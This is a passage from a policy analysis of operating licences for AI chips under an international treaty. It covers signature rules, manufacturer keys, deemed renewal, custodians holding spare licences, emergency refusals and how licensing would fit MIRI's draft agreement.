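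Frequent renewals are especially inconvenient for data centres that have no outside connection for security reasons. Petrie and Aarne propose fitting them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, so licences could enter without secrets leaving. This would make weekly renewal easier, but the data centres would depend on the issuers as much as before.

### The second clock

A chip's ruleset may expire as well as its operating licence. In Aarne and Petrie's example, a ruleset lasts perhaps three months, though the first versions might last only a month so that governments could fix early faults quickly. A chip with both controls runs only while both are valid. If B's licences have 120 days left but its ruleset expires in 20, its chips stop in 20 days.

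Licences and rulesets can have different signature rules. In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, every "approver", a state or bloc with a say over rulesets, must sign each new version. This protects states from unwelcome changes as long as the old rules stay in force until everyone accepts new ones. But if the old rules expire, any one approver can stop the whole system, or threaten to, by refusing to sign the next version. Even if a treaty let any one of five issuers renew B's licences, B's chips could still stop because a single approver had refused to sign the new ruleset.

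The approver's own chips would lock as well, so a state with a million of them would lose much more by carrying out the threat than a state with 5,000.

Aarne and Petrie propose letting fewer approvers extend the life of the current version. If one signature is enough for an extension, no approver can hold the others hostage by refusing to sign. But a single approver could then cheat. Suppose five approvers learn of a new danger and agree on a stricter ruleset. One of them could sign it in public, secretly extend the old version and keep using the old rules in some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer ruleset existed.

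Requiring a majority for extensions makes this kind of cheating harder, but it makes hostage-taking easier again. With three approvers, a majority is two, so any two can refuse an extension until the third gives in. They could also sign an extension and keep the file to themselves, so that only the third state's chips would lock. This would fail if the third state obtained a single leaked copy, because an extension works on every chip.

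Aarne and Petrie suggest two further remedies for secret extensions. Chips could report which version they are running, although a government might claim that some had been lost in transit and could not report. Or each approver could keep its private key inside a secure processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details of the second idea to further research.

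The issuers can also use licence renewal to make B install new rules. Petrie and Aarne describe licences that specify the oldest firmware version a chip may run. If the issuers raised that minimum version, B's next licence would work only after B had installed the new ruleset. An urgent safety rule could then reach every chip within one licence period, but B could no longer reject a new rule and keep its chips running.

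### The chip maker's key

All these signature rules are software or stored data on the chip. Petrie and Aarne give a short program in which the chip stores a list of authorised signers and the number k, and counts valid signatures until it reaches k. They note that an update can change both the list and the counting rule. Anyone who can get such an update onto B's chips can therefore change the treaty's voting rule in practice without amending the treaty.

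On existing chips, the manufacturer can override the signature requirement, because it signs the firmware that would hold the issuers' public keys. Suppose the treaty requires signatures from three of five issuers, and the manufacturer is based in state A. A's government could order the company to sign firmware that accepts licences from A alone, or firmware with no licence check for A's own data centres. Petrie discusses the risk that a thief or a dishonest employee misuses the manufacturer's key, but a government with legal authority over the company could order it to use the key.

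The first of these versions would work only if B installed it, and B would not do so knowingly. But chip firmware is usually secret, and the update might look like a routine security fix. B might also have little choice if its current version was about to expire. The version without a licence check would be harder to prevent, because A would be glad to install it.

The early proposal by CNAS (2024) named the manufacturer as a possible licensor, but a treaty with its own issuers may never mention the manufacturer or its home state's power over it.

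*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement among the states where companies produce the most advanced chips. These states could require each chip to have a processor that needs an ongoing signed certificate from a counterparty, and they could revise the security features later. A country that only buys chips would have little say in who the counterparty was.

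One solution is to hardwire the issuers' public keys into the chip's circuits, where no update can change them, as Petrie does in his 2025 design. Nobody, including the manufacturer, can then change the list of issuers after production. But if A left the treaty, nobody could remove its key from chips already in use, and if the issuers lost too many private keys, the chips would become unusable.

Aarne and Petrie would configure the approvers' keys during assembly and let each major bloc have a representative in the factory. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices, for example one in 1,000. If someone had put the wrong keys into 1,000 chips, the chance that the sample included at least one of them would be:

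1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Inspectors who test a sample would almost certainly notice a change to all 100,000 of B's chips, but would have only a 26% chance of catching a change to 300 chips meant for A's own use. Sampling also can't reveal what a later update will do, so several governments would have to inspect and sign the updates too.

### Proving that nobody signed

If B reports that thieves have taken 5,000 chips, other governments will want proof that nobody is still renewing the chips' licences. Proving this is much harder than proving that somebody has signed a licence.

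Petrie and Aarne, writing about firmware updates, think that proving a signature was never given would probably require evidence from the hardware of every device that contains the private key. The same problem applies to licences. Other states would have to trust that the list of devices was complete, since a government could have copied its key before the monitoring began. Petrie advises issuers to keep several backups in different places, so that an attacker can't permanently disable the chips by destroying every copy of the keys, but each backup is another device to check because it might have signed a licence.

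The number of issuers that must provide this evidence again depends on k. If a licence needs three of five signatures and three issuers can show that they did not sign, no valid licence can exist, because only two issuers are left. The evidence must therefore cover as many issuers as the blocking group contains. If one signature is enough, all five issuers must account for every copy of their keys, whereas if all five must sign, evidence from one reliable issuer is sufficient. The one-signature rule protects B best against an arbitrary cutoff, but makes it hardest for other states to be sure that B's missing chips are switched off.

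If B's chips stop and it wants to know who refused, it can ask each issuer to produce its signature. An issuer that signed can do so at once, so one that can't probably never signed. But the example licence in Petrie's 2024 design has no date. If B's chips stopped on Friday, A could sign the licence the following Monday and claim that it had signed on Thursday and the file had been lost. The secure processor that Aarne and Petrie suggest for approvers' keys could time-stamp every signature. If A kept its licence key in such a device, and other governments had made sure that no copies existed elsewhere, they could check A's claim.

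## Treaty terms that would bind the issuer

A reliable record of signatures would let other governments check whether state A had refused to renew state B's licences. The treaty would determine whether A was entitled to refuse, and if it left the point open, A could refuse for almost any reason. Drafters could add clauses to narrow that freedom, but most of them would also slow the response to a state that really was cheating, and a determined issuer could find a way around almost any single clause.

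### A duty to renew

The basic clause would require A to deliver new licences for all of B's registered chips by a fixed date unless there was a finding of noncompliance against B. A trade minister who asked the licensing office to wait past that date would be asking it to break the treaty. To prove a breach, B would only have to show that the licences had not arrived by the date and that nobody had recorded a finding.

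The duty to keep renewing until there is a finding would delay enforcement. If inspectors discovered a secret training run and it took six weeks to reach a finding, A would have to keep renewing licences for those six weeks. A could also get around the duty by obtaining a finding on something trivial, such as 40 chips missing from an annual report, and then refusing licences for all 100,000 chips. To prevent this, the clause could limit a refusal to the chips that the finding concerns, unless the body that made the finding extended it to others.

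A closed list of grounds would limit findings to, for example, missing chips, a refused inspection, a training run above the cap, or firmware past its final date. With such a list, A could not refuse renewal because of "current risk levels". But the parties would have to amend the treaty to cover a danger that nobody foresaw.

The list would also have to avoid vague entries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025, requires a state to show its code and data to a technical body before any training run above 10²² operations. The body may request "any additional documentation" and may deny the run if it lacks "sufficient access" to the data. An issuer with the same powers could keep requesting documents until B refused to provide one.

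A could also add conditions through firmware updates that B has to install. Aarne and Petrie describe a possible safeguard, a ratchet that allows the rules on a chip to become only more permissive. The simplest way to build one is to stop forcing updates, so that owners install only those that give them more options. But then the parties couldn't tighten the rules after an accident or make owners fix a security flaw.

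If the parties do add a ground for refusal, it should not apply to pending renewals. Otherwise, A could repeat what happened with India's reactor fuel in 1980.

### Facts, reasons and deadlines

A duty to renew does little to restrain the issuer if the issuer alone decides whether the licence holder has broken the treaty. A separate panel, with members chosen by several parties, could inspect the licence holder's data centres and make findings that the issuer would have to accept.

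This is awkward when A's evidence is secret. If A learned of a hidden data centre from a spy working there, it might let the chips run rather than expose the spy. MIRI's draft relies heavily on national intelligence and requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to both the United States and China. A third country with a source inside either government would have good reason to withhold that source's information.

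A could also disable the panel by refusing to fund it or blocking appointments, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body. So the treaty would need a rule that renewals continue while the panel can't sit, even though a violator's allies could exploit that rule.

Under the next clause, at least 30 days before the licences expired, A would have to either deliver new ones or send B a written refusal. The refusal would have to state the ground, the evidence, the chips concerned and what B had to do to get them running again.

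American agencies work under a similar rule. Section 558(c) of title 5 of the US Code, in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, requires them to decide licence applications within a reasonable time. Before starting proceedings to suspend or withdraw a licence, an agency must normally give the holder written notice of the facts behind the action and a chance to comply.

Early notice could give B time to move evidence of a violation before inspectors arrive. A could also give a reason too vague for B to learn anything from, such as "security concerns". To discourage this, the treaty could let the panel consider only the reasons A gave by the deadline, so that A gains nothing by being vague and can't look for a better excuse later.

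### Deemed renewal

Under section 558(c), a licence for a continuing activity also does not expire until the agency makes a final decision on renewal, if the holder has made a "timely and sufficient application". As the federal judge Robinson explained in *Committee for Open Media v. Federal Communications Commission*, broadcasting licences lasted at most three years, but a hearing on a disputed renewal could take longer. The commission kept the old licence in effect until the hearing was over.

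Each agency can set its own deadline for applications. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule, *Effect of timely renewal application* in the eCFR, normally sets it at 30 days before the licence expires. The operator of a nuclear power plant must submit a "sufficient" application at least five years before expiry to be sure of the protection.

A chip treaty could copy this by treating B's licences as renewed if A had neither renewed nor validly refused them by the deadline. A could try to avoid this by calling every application insufficient, so the treaty could give A five days to point out errors and let an error delay only the chips it concerned. If A found 400 scrapped chips on B's list, for example, only the renewal for those 400 would be delayed.

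The American rule covers only delay. Once the agency finally says no, the licence ends.

A bigger obstacle to using the rule for chips is that an AI chip checks for a signed licence before it runs. A power plant can run on a licence that continues only in law, because its reactor doesn't need a signature to start. If the treaty deems B's licences renewed but A has not signed them, B's 100,000 chips won't work, even though B has a strong legal claim.

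### Licences held by a third party

Deemed renewal therefore works only if somebody already has a signed licence to release. A could sign one extra set of licences in advance and deposit it with a custodian, such as a neutral state or an international body. If the deadline passed without a renewal or a valid refusal, the custodian would send them to B.

Petrie's 2024 design suits this arrangement because its licence files can be stored. Suppose one of B's chips is running on licence 41 and the custodian holds licence 42. If A renews as usual, it sends licence 43 and must then deposit licence 44 as the new spare. Once the chip has used 43, it will reject 42 because its serial number is lower, so B can't build up a hidden reserve from old spares unless it obtains them early.

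The deposit protects B for a limited time, because if A stops signing altogether, B has only the licence it is using and one more. A could also deposit worthless files, although the custodian can check each file's signature with A's public key when the file arrives. A later firmware update might make the chips reject the stored files, so before installing any update, B would be wise to have the custodian test a stored file on a sample chip running that update.

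Nobody could sign spare licences in advance under Petrie's 2025 design, because it uses random numbers. The custodian would instead need its own signing key, which would in effect make it another issuer.

Even a custodian that only stores files has some discretion. Suppose A sends it a one-line refusal on the last day. If the custodian must accept anything A calls a refusal, that line is enough to defeat deemed renewal. If it may reject an inadequate refusal, it becomes the judge of the dispute, and both governments will put pressure on it. The treaty could limit the custodian to checking whether the refusal arrived on time, named a listed ground and had a finding attached, but the custodian could still fail to act, just as A could.

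A similar problem arose in 2026 over Iran's enriched uranium, which the IAEA's director general suggested Kazakhstan might hold. Rozanskij argues in *The Kazakh route for negotiations on Iranian uranium* that the main obstacle was trust, because only Russia and China could guarantee that Iran would get its uranium back if the agreement failed. A custodian of chip licences would need the same kind of backing. Having several custodians, any of which could release the files, would make B safer but would also give a thief more places to steal them from.

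### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA has kept a reserve of reactor fuel since 2019 for states whose supply fails. It owns and controls the reserve, which it says consists of 90 metric tons of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. Jawerth writes in *Fully Stocked and Operational* that this is typically enough to fill a 1,000-megawatt reactor once or refuel it three times. Donors initially pledged $150 million to set up the reserve and run it until 2036.

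The IAEA lists five criteria for a member state that wants the fuel:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant.
- The state can't get fuel on the market, from another government or by any other means.
- The IAEA's latest report on the state concluded that it had not diverted any declared nuclear material.
- The IAEA's Board of Governors is not considering any issue about inspections in that state.
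- The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens all its nuclear material to inspection, and the agreement will cover the fuel from the bank.

The board approved these criteria in advance. When a request arrives, the director general decides whether it meets them and keeps the board informed, so the board doesn't have to vote during a crisis. The requesting state must also pay the full cost of restocking the bank and promise to use the uranium only as fuel for a power reactor.

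No state appears to have used the IAEA's fuel bank. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports the plant's statement that nobody had requested the reserve since it opened, and The Times of Central Asia still gave the stock as 90 tons in 2026. IAEA staff expected this, calling the bank "designed to be used rarely" in a 2010 memo quoted by the Arms Control Association. The bank may discourage suppliers from cutting states off, or suppliers may have been reliable anyway. Either way, there is no record of how a director general has handled a disputed request.

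The bank's most useful feature to copy in a chip treaty is that the fuel is already outside the supplier's control when a dispute begins. The fourth criterion would be a poor model, because it excludes a state as soon as the board takes up an issue, before anyone has proved anything. If a chip treaty used the same test, A could block the release of B's spare licences simply by making a complaint.

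The bank would not have helped India at Tarapur either, because the fifth criterion also requires the full inspections that India refused. The bank protects a state that accepts the inspection rules but loses its supply for another reason.

Digital licences are much easier to stockpile than uranium. The first shipment to the IAEA's uranium bank took more than four weeks to arrive from France, and the agency needed transit agreements with China and Russia to move fuel in and out. A custodian could hold a spare licence for every chip in the world and deliver them within minutes.

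### Running during a dispute

Deemed renewal applies when the issuer stays silent. If A refuses in writing and B contests the refusal, the treaty must also settle whether B's chips can run until the panel decides. If the chips kept running, A couldn't use the delay to pressure B into a concession, but a violator would have a reason to contest every refusal.

How much a violator could gain depends on the cap. At the 10²⁰ operations a second assumed earlier, B's 100,000 chips could complete this many in a 21-day dispute:

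21 × 86,400 seconds × 10²⁰ ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations

That is 18% of the 10²⁷ cap that Aguirre proposed, so a treaty with that cap could probably tolerate a three-week dispute. But MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the same chips could exceed that limit in less than three hours.

With a cap that low, the chips could keep running only under restrictions. The draft would let the technical body limit the bandwidth between chips, because training, at least with 2025 methods, needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors installed slower connections while the panel deliberated, B's hospitals and banks could keep using their existing models. The safeguard would fail if B had found a way to train over slow connections, which is partly why the draft would restrict research into such methods.

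### What chips may do without a licence

A baseline ruleset would give B some protection even if all the other clauses failed. Petrie and colleagues suggest approving particular models and also allowing any computation on a group of chips too small to be dangerous. The chips would have to confirm that the group was small and had only a slow connection to the outside.

MIRI's draft offers a possible size. It leaves groups of up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside its monitoring. At full speed, such a group would reach the draft's limit on training after about two years:

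10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

A hospital could do a lot with 16 chips. B's large data centres would be harder to protect this way, because B would have to split them into thousands of groups and prove that the groups were not working together.

A could weaken the baseline by never approving any models for it. To guard against this, the treaty could include an initial list of approved models and let a neutral body add to it. Petrie and colleagues warn against letting each state approve its own work, because that could undermine the international rules.

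Aarne and Petrie think a generous baseline would make expiry much less catastrophic, perhaps enough that a ruleset would need no separate extension procedure. But they consider such a baseline technically very challenging for early chips, and they expect major states would still refuse to be shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

### Unrelated demands and compensation

Another clause could forbid A from refusing, delaying or attaching conditions to a licence in order to obtain anything except compliance with the treaty. If A's ambassador hinted during tariff talks that the licences might be late, B would have evidence of a breach. A would give up the right to withhold licences as a countermeasure when B broke some other agreement. The clause would also rule out much of the bargaining that a mutual veto is meant for.

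The ban is easy to evade because it concerns motives, and A can cite a proper ground while hiding its real one. Requiring A to publish the date and result of every renewal would help, because B could then see whether A had renewed state C's licences on the same facts. The treaty could also name the most likely abuses. MIRI's draft does this for the use of force, where it lists territorial acquisition, regime change and resource extraction as forbidden aims. A chip treaty could add pressure over tariffs to that list.

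A compensation clause would require A to pay B for wrongful refusals. If the treaty fixed compensation at the $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier, a ten-day stoppage of all B's chips would cost A $48 million. A might willingly pay that to win a tariff cut worth $500 million, so the clause could not replace the duty to renew. A might also refuse to pay, unless the treaty had required it to deposit money beforehand. A deposit covering a thirty-day stoppage would be $144 million.

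The threat of a large bill could also make an honest issuer hesitate when it had good evidence of a dangerous training run. To avoid this, the parties could pay B from a common fund if A had acted on reasonable evidence that turned out to be wrong. A would pay only if it had missed a deadline or had no listed ground.

### An emergency refusal

These protections take time, which is a serious problem if B is hours away from creating something dangerous. Section 558(c) waives its notice rule for wilful violations and for cases where "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". In a chip treaty, the word "interest" alone would let A skip notice whenever it wanted. A safer exception would be narrow and short, and a panel would review it quickly.

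Suppose a 90-day licence covers B's chips from 1 March to 29 May. If each chip's licence is a single 90-day file, A can't use nonrenewal in an emergency, because a refusal in March wouldn't stop the chips until the end of May. A could instead sign nine ten-day files for each chip and leave them with the custodian, which would send B one set at a time. B would still have a right to 90 days of use, but its chips could run for at most ten days after a refusal.

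In an emergency, A could tell the custodian to withhold one set of files from a named site. The panel would have to rule before the next set was due. Unless it had confirmed the danger by then, the custodian would release that next set, and A could not use the same facts again. The dates might run as follows:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The licence begins. The custodian holds nine sets of files for it and nine spare sets for the following 90 days |
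| 14 March | A reports a forbidden training run at a site with 20,000 chips and sends an emergency refusal to B, the panel and the custodian |
| 20 March | The site's files run out at midnight and its chips stop. B's other 80,000 chips receive their next files |
| 26 March | Inspectors have found no forbidden run. The panel rules for B, and the site restarts at midnight |
| 30 March | The panel's deadline, if it had not yet ruled |
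| 15 April | B applies to renew the 90-day licence |
| 20 April | The last day on which A can point out errors in the application |
| 29 April | The deadline for A to renew or to refuse in writing. A does neither |
| 30 May | The next 90 days begin, and the custodian starts to release the spare files |

The false alarm stops 20,000 chips for six days, which costs B about $5.8 million in lost rent. If the alarm had been true, the site would have kept training from 14 to 20 March:

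7 × 86,400 seconds × 2 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

This is about 1% of Aguirre's cap but 12 times MIRI's. Under a limit as low as MIRI's, even ten-day licence files would expire too slowly, so inspectors at the site would have to cut the power.

If the panel were still undecided on 30 March, B's chips would restart under this design. Drafters who feared a catastrophe more than a wrongful shutdown could reverse this default, but A could then keep the chips off for as long as the panel stayed undecided.

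Some emergencies concern everyone, such as the discovery that a common training method is far more dangerous than researchers thought. MIRI's draft would let the head of the technical body lower the limits on training at once if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. This power is harder to abuse than a refusal aimed at one state, because the new limit would apply to every party, including the most powerful.

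### Who decides in MIRI's draft

The Executive Council in MIRI's draft would at first consist only of the United States and China, and any active decision would need both. Three articles determine what could happen to a state's chips:

| | Article VII: checking how chips are used | Article XI: disputes | Article XII: protective actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could happen to chips | The council may disable them remotely, or their owner may have to power them off | The council may restrict their use or make the state give them up | Another state may sabotage, seize or destroy them |
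| Who decides | The council for remote disabling; the technical body for a power-off | The council | Any party, by itself |
| Grounds | Nobody can verify compliance well enough | A violation | Credible evidence of forbidden work aimed at superintelligence, under way or imminent |
| Review | Either council member can veto the technical body | The article provides for none | The council, afterwards |

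Article XI has some of the protections discussed above. A party with a concern must first notify the state it suspects, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. If that does not settle the matter, the council can collect evidence and decide whether there was a violation. Only the accused state faces deadlines, so the council can take as long as it likes. MIRI's researchers hope the process would be fast enough that states would wait for a ruling before taking protective action.

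Under Article XII, parties do not have to wait before they act. Protective actions are a last resort, and trade restrictions, sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first, except in emergencies. A state that acts must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, although it may delay this until "security permits". Other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action.

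Neither article mentions operating licences. They appear only in the notes on withdrawal, as one way to make leaving the treaty harder. If a country left, the others could stop approving its licences. MIRI's draft omits this option. A treaty that included it would have to say whether the issuer must keep renewing licences during the 12 months' notice that the draft requires. If the issuer could stop, a state that gave notice could lose the use of its chips within weeks, so it would do better to leave without warning.

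The draft's closest equivalent to a licence is the approval that Article IV requires for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. American and Chinese inspectors must both agree in writing before such a run can start. The article does not require them to give reasons for refusing or to answer by a deadline.

If drafters added chip licences to this text, the effect would depend on which article covered them. Under Article XI, the United States could not stop licensing Chinese chips without a decision that China could block. Under Article XII, it could refuse licences based on its own reading of the evidence and explain the decision later, and it could block a finding against itself when the council reviewed the refusal. China would have the same powers over American chips if it signed their licences. Brazil or India could lose its licences under either article and would have no vote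 on the council.
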